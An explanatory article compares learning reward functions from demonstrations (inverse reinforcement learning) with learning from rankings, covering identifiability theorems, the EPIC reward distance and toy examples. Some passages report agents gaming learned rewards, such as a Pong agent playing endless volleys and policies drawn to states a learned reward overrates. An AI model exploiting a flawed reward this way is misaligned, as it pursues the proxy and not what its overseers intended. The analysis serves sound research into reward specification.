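# Learning Reward Functions from Demonstrations or from Rankings: How Far They Extend to Unseen States

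## Two ways to learn a reward, and what counts as an unseen state

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that acts step by step, learns to collect a high total of numerical rewards. A reward function determines these rewards. In a video game, the designer can base it on the score. For most other tasks, nobody can write a satisfactory reward function, so researchers try to learn one from people.

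Reward-learning methods mostly use two kinds of data, demonstrations and rankings. Demonstrations are recordings of someone doing the task well, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from them. Rankings are judgements about which behaviour is better, usually pairwise comparisons, and ranking-based methods fit a reward function that gives the preferred behaviour a higher total reward. Both kinds of data cover only a small part of what the agent may later encounter, but the learned function assigns a reward to every state. Whether those rewards are meaningful in unseen states depends a good deal on how "unseen" is defined.

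### A dish and a rack

In *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), a two-armed research robot called the PR2 learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a plate rack. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the dish and rack. An *action* is the set of torques that the motors apply in the next instant. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. The same action can lead to different next states because, for example, a wet plate sometimes slips. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or probabilities over actions, in each state. Acting in the environment produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. Many formulations multiply a reward that arrives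 t steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the true reward is 20 for putting a dish upright in its slot, −50 for breaking it and −1 for every step. A trajectory that puts the dish in its slot upright in eight steps has an undiscounted return of 12, and one that breaks the dish after five steps has a return of −55. The robot's designer does not know these reward values and must infer them.

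A robot can also copy the demonstrator's actions without learning a reward. This approach, behavioural cloning, often works on small problems. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes how it fails on longer ones. A small mistake takes the robot slightly outside the states in its training data, where another mistake is more likely, and the errors compound until the robot is far from anything it learned from. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) repeats Stuart Russell's argument that even a change in how noisy the dynamics are can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still describes the task. If the rack is moved to the other side of the sink, the copied torques no longer work, but the goal is still a dish upright in its slot, and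 the robot can work out new motions for reaching it.

The argument holds for the reward that the person actually had. If the rack stood left of the sink in every demonstration, "dish in the rack" and "dish thirty centimetres left of the tap" fit the data equally well, but only the first is still right when the rack is moved. This is an example of partial identifiability, where several reward functions fit the data equally well however much data there is. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithms for the problem and found that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. They chose among these rewards with heuristics that favour those under which the observed policy does better than the alternatives by a wide margin.

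The reward that the learned function assigns to a new state therefore depends heavily on how the designer represents states. If the function is a table with a separate entry for each state, one entry can't be inferred from another. According to *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), rewards built on features, which are measurable properties that many states share, generalise better and can transfer between scenarios that have the same features.

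*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes an early large-scale study. The researchers recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers, on a road network of over 300,000 segments, and described each path by 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. A slow local road that no cab used still gets a reward, because cabs used or avoided other roads like it. The researchers assumed that one set of weights would serve every destination, and did not test this separately.

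### Learning from demonstrations

Ziebart and colleagues also supplied the loss function that much later IRL work builds on. It starts from a model of the demonstrator, who produces a trajectory τ with probability

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp(G_\theta(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(G_\theta(\tau')).$$

Here θ denotes the reward function's adjustable parameters (feature weights or neural network weights), G_θ(τ) is the return of trajectory τ under that reward, and Z is a normalising sum over all trajectories τ′ that the dynamics allow. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. The demonstrator can therefore make mistakes, but large ones are rare. The method is called "maximum entropy" because, among all distributions that match the demonstrations' average feature counts, this one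 has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no further preference for one trajectory over another. The formula is exact for deterministic dynamics. For random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that also weights each trajectory by its transition probabilities.

Given N demonstrations τ₁ to τ_N, training minimises the negative log-probability of the data:

$$L_{\text{demo}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_\theta(\tau_i) + \log Z(\theta).$$

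Finn and colleagues write the same loss with a cost in place of a reward, which only flips the sign. The first term pushes up the return of the demonstrated trajectories, and on its own it would drive all rewards towards infinity. The log Z term prevents this by pushing down the return of every possible trajectory in proportion to its probability under the current model. For rewards that are linear in features, the two effects balance when the model's expected feature counts equal the demonstrated ones.

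Suppose the robot has three possible trajectories: lower the dish gently, drop it in from a height, or push it in sideways. All three start with a return of 0, so each has probability 1/3. The single demonstration shows gentle lowering. If each return could be adjusted separately, the gradient would raise the return of gentle lowering by 2/3 and reduce the other two by 1/3 each. Those two returns would fall, even though neither trajectory appears in the data, because the demonstrator could have chosen them and did not.

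The quality of that inference depends on which trajectories are included in Z. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, warn that nobody observes this set, and that a wrong guess about it can spoil the inferred reward. If a robot includes motions that no human arm can make, it would treat their absence from the data as evidence that the person dislikes them. Summing over the set is also the most computationally demanding part of the method when there are many states and actions.

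### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot produce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. They extended earlier work on learning from preferences to neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. For each comparison, a person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them.

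The loss rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For two clips σ₁ and σ₂, short pieces of trajectory, the probability that the person prefers σ₁ is

$$P_\theta(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp(G_\theta(\sigma_1))}{\exp(G_\theta(\sigma_1)) + \exp(G_\theta(\sigma_2))},$$

which is a logistic function of the difference in returns. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 5 gives over 99%. The training loss sums over all comparisons:

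$$L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P_\theta(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P_\theta(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\right].$$

The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person chose σ₁, (0, 1) if they chose σ₂ and (½, ½) for a tie. Each comparison pushes the winner's return up and the loser's down by one minus the probability that the model gave to the winner, so this amount shrinks as the model comes to agree with the person. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, because people make mistakes even on obvious pairs.

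In the toy case, a judgement that gentle lowering is better than dropping pushes the score for gentle lowering up by ½ and the score for dropping down by ½. The sideways push does not appear in the loss, so its score changes only if the reward function shares parameters between trajectories, as a neural network does. The size of that change depends on how similarly the network represents the trajectories. However, comparisons have the advantage that they can include bad behaviour. A person who sees a clip of a falling plate can mark it down directly, whereas a method that learns only from good demonstrations has to infer that dropping is bad from its model of the demonstrator.

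Jeon and colleagues fit both rules into one formula, in which a person chooses from a set of options and the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its return. The set contains two options for a comparison and every trajectory for a demonstration. Their example is a small grid with a rug and a goal. Comparing a path over the rug with a path around it, when both end at the goal, rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug but gives no information about the goal. A single demonstration of going around the rug to the goal also rules out rewards that penalise the goal and rewards for getting the rug dirty. One demonstration therefore narrows the candidate rewards more than one comparison does, provided the person really did choose from the whole set.

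One weakness of the Bradley-Terry rule is its assumption that people judge clips by the sum of the rewards in them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, it escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because the crash has not happened yet, but most people would surely choose the second. Knox and colleagues propose scoring a clip by how far its actions fall short of optimal ones, which predicted their human subjects' choices better than summed rewards did. Summing rewards is still the usual method, including for language models, where the same loss trains a *reward model*, a network that scores a response to a prompt.

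### Four meanings of "unseen"

Arora and Doshi define generalisation in IRL as extrapolation to states and actions absent from the demonstrations, and to new initial states. This definition covers rather different situations.

The mildest case is a new trajectory from the training source, such as one from the same person in the same kitchen on another day. The exact joint angles may be new, but they come from the same distribution as the training data.

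An unvisited state is one that the agent could reach in the training environment but that does not occur in the data. If no demonstrator ever dropped a dish, a dish on the floor is an unvisited state. Expert demonstrations leave especially many states unvisited because experts stay close to a good route. Researchers use the term *coverage* for how well the training data represent the states and actions that matter for the policy later chosen.

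The task can also change, through a new start, a new goal or new dynamics, as when the rack moves or the plates get heavier. A state is unreachable if no policy could get to it from the start in the training environment, and some of these states may become reachable when the task changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A. If the way to A is blocked, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

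Finally, the agent reaches new states because it optimises the learned reward, even if the environment stays the same. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all comparisons at the beginning of training, the reward captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence. States reached this way are often unvisited, and they are more dangerous than unvisited states picked at random because optimisation moves the policy towards whatever the reward overrates.

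An action can also be unseen in a familiar state. The robot may have held a plate above the slot in hundreds of recordings, but the demonstrator always lowered it and never let go. A demonstration shows only one action per visit to a state, so when many actions are possible, nearly all of them are unseen even in states that the data cover well. The maximum-entropy loss still constrains the reward for letting go, through Z, if the learner's dynamics model predicts the fall correctly. The comparison loss does so directly only if some clip shows a release. If the reward depends only on states, the relevant score is that of the state in which the plate lands.

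### Ways of measuring generalisation

The easiest measure to compute is *held-out accuracy*, the share of comparisons that the learned reward predicts correctly on data from the same source that was kept out of training. Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, for each of their reward networks and used the loss on it to decide how strongly to regularise the network. For demonstrations, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 20% of the usable taxi trips and predicted the other 7,403 from origin and destination. The most likely route under the learned reward shared 79% of its distance with the route driven, against 72% for a baseline that picks the fastest route from expected travel times. Such tests cover new trajectories from the training source, but they don't establish that the reward is accurate in the states an agent reaches by optimising it. A reward can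 predict held-out preferences well yet produce bad behaviour when an agent optimises it, a failure known as *reward misidentification*.

The *retraining test* checks for that failure. The researcher freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch and scores that policy by the true reward. The *regret* is how much less true return the new policy gets than the best policy. Starting from scratch matters, as Gleave and colleagues saw in PointMaze, a simulated maze in which a point must get around a wall to a goal. They used adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy together. The policy trained alongside a state-only reward had a true return of −5.4, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. A new policy trained from scratch on that learned reward got −27.3. The learned reward was apparently sound along the paths taken by the original policy but misleading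 elsewhere.

In the training environment, the retraining test covers the states that optimisation leads to, along with any unvisited states and unseen actions that the new policy tries. It covers changed starts, goals or dynamics only if the researcher repeats it under those changes. Gleave and colleagues, who call it the rollout method, note that a good reward fails if the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise it, and that a bad reward passes if its faults lie off the path the policy takes. The wrong order of B and C is a fault of this kind. Good behaviour also does not prove that the reward was recovered. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's level, even though it may never find the expert's reward.

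A third approach compares the learned reward with the true one directly, without training any policy. Plain subtraction will not do. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and so does *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Points for bringing the dish nearer to the rack, with a matching deduction for taking it away again, are shaping of this sort. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, removes both effects. It first converts each reward r into a canonical form,

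$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar{m}.$$

Here m(x) is the average reward for leaving state x by a random action A and landing in a random state S′, and m̄ is the average of m(S) over random starting states S. S, S′ and A are drawn independently from fixed distributions. Any shaping cancels between the terms. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over transitions drawn from a chosen distribution, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1.

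EPIC is meant above all for changed environments. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a three-by-three grid that lead to the same best policy as long as every move succeeds, so that a retraining test there could not tell them apart. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, and once the floor is slippery the best routes do differ. A theorem backs this up for finite problems:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

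where r is the true reward, ‖r‖₂ measures its size, and K is a number large enough that K times the coverage probability of any transition is at least the probability with which either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. The bound holds under any dynamics for which such a K exists. If a policy uses a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, there is none. Uniform coverage always works, but K can then be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. That is ten million for a thousand states and ten actions, too much for the bound to be of practical use unless the distance is tiny.

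Gleave and colleagues also built a reward to defeat their own measure. "Mirage" equals the true PointMaze reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's transitions, 0.017 on a random policy's, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. A policy trained on it got a true return of about −30. No test that treats the reward as a black box, including the retraining test, can find a fault on transitions it never samples.

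EPIC samples broadly by drawing S and S′ independently. *STARC* (2023), which presents a general framework for such distances, notes that the canonical form therefore includes jumps between states that no action could connect. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. A large EPIC distance may thus come partly from transitions that can never happen. All these distances also require the true reward or a trusted stand-in, so they are largely limited to simulated tasks where the researchers wrote the reward themselves.

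## What unlimited demonstrations or rankings could reveal

A reward learned from a small data set can be wrong because the teacher gave too few demonstrations or rankings, but some errors would remain even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which errors would remain for several kinds of data. They treat each kind of data as a function of the true reward. For example, the reward determines the probability that a demonstrator takes each action. Several rewards can produce the same data, which is called partial identifiability. This does no harm if those rewards all lead to the same best policy, because a robot can then use any of them.

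The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1. The reward r(s, a, s′) may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

### Changes to a reward that the data may not show

The best-known change of this kind is potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that EPIC cancels out. Let Φ be 5 when the robot holds the dish over the rack and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Moving from the sink to the rack then earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The next move away costs 5, and because it comes one step later it takes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 off the return, so the two cancel. Hovering over the rack forever gains nothing either, since each step there costs 0.5 and the discounted total again comes to 4.5. For any piece of trajectory ζ that runs for n steps from s₀ to sₙ, shaping changes the return to

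$$G'(\zeta) = G(\zeta) + \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

As n grows, γⁿ goes to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every trajectory from the same start changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, but the rewards for single transitions can change a great deal. Anyone inspecting the shaped reward would see a bonus for holding a dish over the rack, and might conclude that the person values this for its own sake.

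Economists faced the same problem when they inferred people's preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it through work by Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and notes that the rewards these economists could not tell apart differ by potential shaping.

A *mask* is a cruder change. It leaves the reward untouched outside some set X of transitions,

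$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') \quad \text{for all } (s,a,s') \notin X,$$

and allows any values at all inside X. If X contains the transitions that the robot can never reach, for instance, the rewards in a permanently locked room can be anything.

When an action has several possible outcomes, reward can also shift between them as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. Suppose that letting go of a wet plate puts it in the slot 80% of the time, for a reward of 20, and breaks it 20% of the time, for a reward of −50. The average is 6. Giving both outcomes a reward of 6 leaves letting go as attractive as before, but the reward no longer distinguishes a stored plate from a broken one.

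### What demonstrators leave open

Take a demonstrator who always acts optimally and who, when several actions are equally good, takes each of them some of the time. (The second condition rules out the reward of zero everywhere.) Unlimited data then show the full set of best actions in every state that the demonstrator visits. Theorem 3.6 of Skalse and colleagues describes the rewards that remain. A reward r′ fits if there is a function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

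$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\bigr] \;\le\; \Psi(s),$$

with equality for the best actions and no others. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′, and Ψ(s) is the return that an optimal policy gets from s under r′. In visited states, the best actions must be the demonstrated ones. In all other states they can be any actions whatever.

The demonstrations therefore barely constrain the rewards in unvisited states. The only restriction is that leaving the demonstrator's usual states must not become attractive. Suppose γ = 0.9 and r′ gives 1,000 per step while a broken dish lies on the floor, a return of 10,000 from the moment it lands. If r′ also gives −10,000 for dropping the dish, the return for dropping it is −10,000 + 0.9 × 10,000 = −1,000, so the demonstrator's behaviour is still optimal. A robot that optimises r′ will put the dish in the rack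 if it starts from the usual state, but if it starts beside a broken dish, it will leave it there.

Such a reward does no harm if the robot starts where the demonstrator did and plans perfectly. But reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, and r′ gives no useful guidance to a policy that enters unvisited states.

The maximum-entropy methods assume a noisily rational demonstrator instead, one whose mistakes are rarer the more they cost. In one common version, the probabilities π of two actions a and b in the same state satisfy

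$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \exp\bigl(\beta\,[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)]\bigr),$$

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how consistent the demonstrator is. Unlimited data fix these ratios, and so, if the learner knows β, they fix every difference between two actions in the same state. They leave the overall level of Q in each state open, and changing that level is exactly what potential shaping does. Theorem 3.4 accordingly leaves three freedoms: potential shaping, redistribution between outcomes, and a mask of unreachable transitions. If the learner does not know β, the scale of the reward is open as well.

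Unvisited states are no longer part of the problem, because this demonstrator takes every action with some positive probability. Unlimited data therefore include every reachable state, even those with broken dishes. The theorem does not establish how long it would take to collect such data.

Designers can remove more of the freedom by restricting the reward function. If the reward depends only on the current state, redistribution is impossible, and most shaping usually is too. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the data determine a state-only reward up to an added constant exactly when the only functions Φ that make Φ(s) minus the discounted average of Φ(s′) the same for every action in each state are constants. If one action leads to the rack and another to the floor, Φ must give the rack and the floor the same value. With enough such choices, Φ must be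 constant. However, restricting the reward to states assumes something about the person. Someone who cares how the robot handles a dish, as well as where it ends up, has a state-only reward only if the state records the handling.

### What comparisons leave open

Now suppose that a person compares pieces of trajectory, of any length and from any starting point, and makes mistakes at exactly the rate that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. With unlimited answers, only the rewards of impossible transitions stay open. This is Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues, and the proof is short. Compare a clip of a single transition x with an empty clip, whose return is 0. If the person prefers x with probability p, then

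$$r(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula solved for the reward, where β measures how consistent the person is. Shaping would change the returns of clips with different endpoints by different amounts, so it would change the person's answers. Redistribution would change them too, because the person sees the outcome, and a plate landing in its slot and a plate breaking are two different clips.

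Comparisons reveal less about the reward if the person can compare only whole trajectories that begin at a starting state. By Theorem 3.9, these comparisons cannot determine the rewards of unreachable transitions or rule out potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at all starting states. With a single starting state and a reward that depends only on the state and action, noisy comparisons of whole trajectories have no advantage over noisily rational demonstrations, because both leave exactly the same rewards possible. In this idealised setting, the advantage of comparisons comes from showing people parts of trajectories that start partway through and from showing them an action's possible outcomes separately.

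An ambiguity that Theorem 3.8 excludes returns in practice, because nobody can watch an empty clip and experimenters usually show two clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward raises the undiscounted sums of two equally long clips by the same amount. This leaves the rankings unchanged but can change the best policy. In a grid world where each step earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. They report that this problem arose dramatically in their own experiments, and suggest that it may partly explain why so many studies force all episodes to have the same length.

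### Why mistakes carry information

A person who sometimes makes mistakes when comparing clips reveals more than one who never does, because error-free answers show only which clip has the higher return, while the rate of errors also shows by how much. Knox and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe action always earns 0. The risky one has a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of losing 10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action is better, with an average of 0.5. If it is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a person who compares the three outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so even unlimited answers cannot identify the better action.

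Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, a person would wrongly choose safety over a win about 1.7 times in 100,000 if a win is worth 11, and 12 times in 100,000 if it is worth 9. Unlimited answers would show which value is correct, but a few thousand would include almost no errors in either case. If people also answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, detecting the difference would take millions of repeats of this comparison.

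Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons of fragments determine the reward up to a positive scaling factor in some environments. In others, the comparisons leave open any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zeros at zero, and such a change can alter the best policy. These comparisons are the main exception to the paper's finding that most common kinds of data suffice for computing an optimal policy within one fixed environment, though changes in the dynamics are much harder to cover. One remedy for the ambiguity in comparisons is to ask people to judge gambles, such as "safety, or a coin toss between winning and losing?" Their answers recover the relative sizes of the returns without relying on mistakes in their judgements.

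Knox and colleagues instead assume that people judge clips by how far the actions in them fall short of optimal. Under this rule, even error-free answers identify the set of optimal policies, because people always rank optimal clips highest. The rule requires people to recognise optimal behaviour, which is a demanding assumption in an unfamiliar task. In a deterministic task without discounting, judging clips this way is equivalent to summing rewards shaped with Φ(s) equal to the best return available from s. A learner that assumes people judge clips by summed reward would therefore learn a shaped version of the reward.

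Estimates of reward differences inferred from people's mistakes are only as good as the model of those mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, an even split between two options means that they are equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, observes that it can also mean that the difference was hard to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are βΔ plus a bias, where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see on careful reflection and β is the attention they give that pair. If β is the same for all pairs and there is no bias, β only rescales the reward. If β varies, no number of labels can separate it from Δ, and a Bradley-Terry fit can rank a worse option first even when most people choose the better option in every pair.

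Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The log-odds between models contained cycles larger than sampling noise would explain. Giving each model a single score cannot reproduce a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model is wrong for these data. People whose preferences really are circular would produce the same pattern, however, so attention may not be the cause.

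### Why the theorems need every pair

In these theorems, "unlimited data" means that the person compares every possible pair again and again, without limit. Skalse and colleagues make this assumption, which gives the learner the exact probability of each answer. Knox and colleagues include the same condition in their definition, which requires every pair of clips of a given length to appear infinitely often.

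The proof of Theorem 3.8 recovers the reward of a transition from comparisons that include that transition. If no clip contains it, its reward appears in none of the equations and can take any value, however many comparisons of other clips are collected. The theorems on comparisons therefore don't cover generalisation to unvisited states, because they assume there are none. Any conclusion about a state outside the data requires a further assumption about how its reward relates to the others, usually through shared features.

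### Five rooms

Suppose a cleaning robot spends each shift in one of five rooms, and two features describe each room: whether the robot reaches its goal there, and whether it spills something. The rooms are A (1, 0), B (0.5, 0), C (0, 1), D (1, 1) and E (0, 0). The reward for a shift is

$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{goal} + w_2 \cdot \text{spill},$$

and the true weights are 10 and −100. Room A therefore earns 10, B 5, E 0 and C −100. Room D, where the robot reaches its goal but spills something, earns −90. A locked door keeps everyone out of D during training, so D never appears in the data.

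Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes neither the best choice nor an error-free ranking, so we can set w₁ to 1. The true w₂ is then −10, and the true score of D is −9.

| Data | Values of w₂ that fit | Score of D (A scores 1) | Could D beat A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of A | at most 1 | at most 2 | yes |
| Ranking A, B, C | below 0.5 | below 1.5 | yes |
| Ranking A, B, E, C | below 0 | below 1 | no |

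An optimal demonstrator who always chooses A shows only that a spill is worth no more than a goal. Ranking C below B shows that a spill is worth less than half a goal. Both are consistent with a reward that treats spills as mildly good, and a robot with that reward would go into D as soon as someone unlocked the door. Nothing happens in room E, so if E ranks above C, a spill is worse than nothing, and adding one to A must make A worse.

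If D had been open instead of locked, the demonstrator's choice of A over D would have ruled out any w₂ above 0 without any comparisons. As Jeon and colleagues warned, the implications of a demonstration depend on what else the demonstrator could have done.

Even the full ranking allows w₂ = −0.01, which scores D at 0.99, well above B. Comparisons of longer trajectories can narrow the range of w₂. If the person prefers two shifts in E to one in A and one in C, then 1 + w₂ must be below 0, and D falls below E. The person has in effect judged D without seeing it, because one shift in A and one in C together have the same feature totals as one shift in D.

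A noisily rational demonstrator would in principle reveal both weights exactly. With β = 1 and the true weights, the logarithm of P(A)/P(E) is w₁ = 10 and the logarithm of P(E)/P(C) is −w₂ = 100. In practice, 10,000 demonstrations would contain about 9,933 of A, 67 of B and quite possibly none of E. Room C would appear e⁻¹¹⁰ (about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸) times as often as A, so no one will ever collect a demonstration of it from this person.

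The absence of C from the demonstrations is still evidence about w₂, but this evidence accumulates slowly. If the learner already knows that w₁ is 10, it needs about 66,000 demonstrations without a single visit to C before it can reject w₂ = 0 with 95% confidence. Comparisons are much more efficient because someone has chosen to ask about C. Five comparisons of E with C are enough if all five favour E, since a person who was indifferent to spills would answer that way only one time in 32.

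The size of the penalty is harder to learn from either kind of data. The person would prefer C to E about once in e¹⁰⁰ answers, so no feasible number of repeats shows whether the penalty for a spill is 50 or 100. A comparison that includes a mixed trajectory is more informative. Ten shifts in A and one in C have an undiscounted return of 10 × 10 − 100 = 0, the same as eleven shifts in E, so the person's answers will split evenly between the two, which determines the ratio of the weights. A person can judge such a trajectory from a description or a simulation, although a demonstrator would practically never produce it.

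All these conclusions about D depend on the formula for the reward. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, if the true reward is linear in known features, fairly few comparisons can in principle extend it to all trajectories, but designers seldom know whether it is linear or which comparisons they need. Suppose the person's reward contains a third term, w₃ × goal × spill, because spills are worse in a room where the work matters. This term is zero in A, B, C and E, so no data from those rooms constrain w₃, and the score of D, which is now 1 + w₂ + w₃, can be any number.

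### When a learner can surpass its teacher

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, offer a theory that favours rankings more openly. It accompanies D-REX, a method that clones a demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of noise to it and ranks the noisier trajectories lower, so that no human has to rank anything. The first theorem gives a condition under which a policy trained on a learned reward does better than the demonstrations:

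$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

J(π*) is the expected true return of the best policy and J(𝒟) is the average true return of the demonstrations, so the left side is how much the best policy improves on the demonstrations. ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. ε_Φ is the largest difference, across features, between the discounted feature totals of the learned policy and the best policy. The theorem also assumes that the learned reward is linear in the features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

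Calculating ε_Φ requires knowing the best policy, π*, but we can bound the regret without ε_Φ. If the learned policy is optimal for the learned reward, its return under that reward is at least as high as that of π*. Switching to the true reward changes each policy's return by at most ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

The remaining term makes the guarantee hard to obtain. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state means that the demonstrator's return must fall short of the best policy's by more than 2. An error of 1 in a single state raises the required gap to more than 200, which is impossible if true rewards lie between −1 and 1, so one badly scored state can cancel the guarantee. Only errors in states that one of the two policies visits can affect the result, but the learned policy goes wherever the learned reward is high, including to states that the learned reward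 overrates. The condition therefore amounts to assuming that the learned reward is already accurate in the unseen states that matter. It applies equally to rewards learned from demonstrations and from rankings, so it gives no reason to prefer rankings.

Proposition 1 uses a small example in which one action leads to a good state, another to a mediocre one and a third to a terrible one. A reward of 1 for the good state and 0 for the other two explains an optimal demonstrator's choice, but treats mediocre and terrible alike. A ranking of all three outcomes forces the learned reward to separate them. As Brown and colleagues note, this matters if the dynamics change and the good state is no longer available. The proposition proves only that such cases exist, and its ranking includes the comparison between the mediocre and terrible states that the demonstrations lack. Given enough data, a noisily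 rational demonstrator would also reveal the difference between those two states.

Proposition 2 compares the volumes of possible weights. If the reward is linear in features, the statement that policy π is at least as good as π′ confines the weight vector w to one side of a plane:

$$w \cdot (\Phi_\pi - \Phi_{\pi'}) \ge 0,$$

where Φ_π now denotes the expected discounted feature totals of π. Demonstrations by an optimal policy give one such cut for each alternative policy. A total ranking of all policies gives these cuts and more, so the volume of weights that satisfy it can't be larger. This is true, but only because a total ranking already names the best policy at the top. It contains everything that an optimal demonstrator could show, by construction.

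Real rankings cover only a few trajectories, often none of them good, and a reward function can then fit the rankings without fitting the demonstrations. In the five rooms, ranking A above B and B above E implies only that w₁ is positive. It allows any value of w₂, even 1,000, whereas demonstrations of A limit w₂ to at most 1.

### Seven random cuts

The most striking result in the paper is a corollary about speed. If each comparison is a random cut through the space of weights, then k cuts leave a fraction 1/2ᵏ of the false weight vectors, and removing x% of them takes

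$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

comparisons. For 99% this is 6.6, so seven comparisons would be enough. Brown and colleagues themselves call random cuts infeasible in practice, and D-REX uses noise to produce a wide variety of ranked trajectories instead.

The corollary's proof also assumes that a given cut is equally likely to eliminate every false weight vector, which is untrue even for random cuts. A vector close to the true one survives most cuts, because few planes pass between the two. With two features, a random cut eliminates a vector at an angle of θ degrees from the true one with probability θ/180. Averaging the chance of surviving k cuts over all angles gives 1/(k + 1). Seven random cuts therefore leave 12.5% of the directions on average, where the corollary predicts 0.8%, and removing 99% takes 99 cuts. With many features, random cuts do come close to halving the volume each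 time, but the small fraction left can still contain very different rewards.

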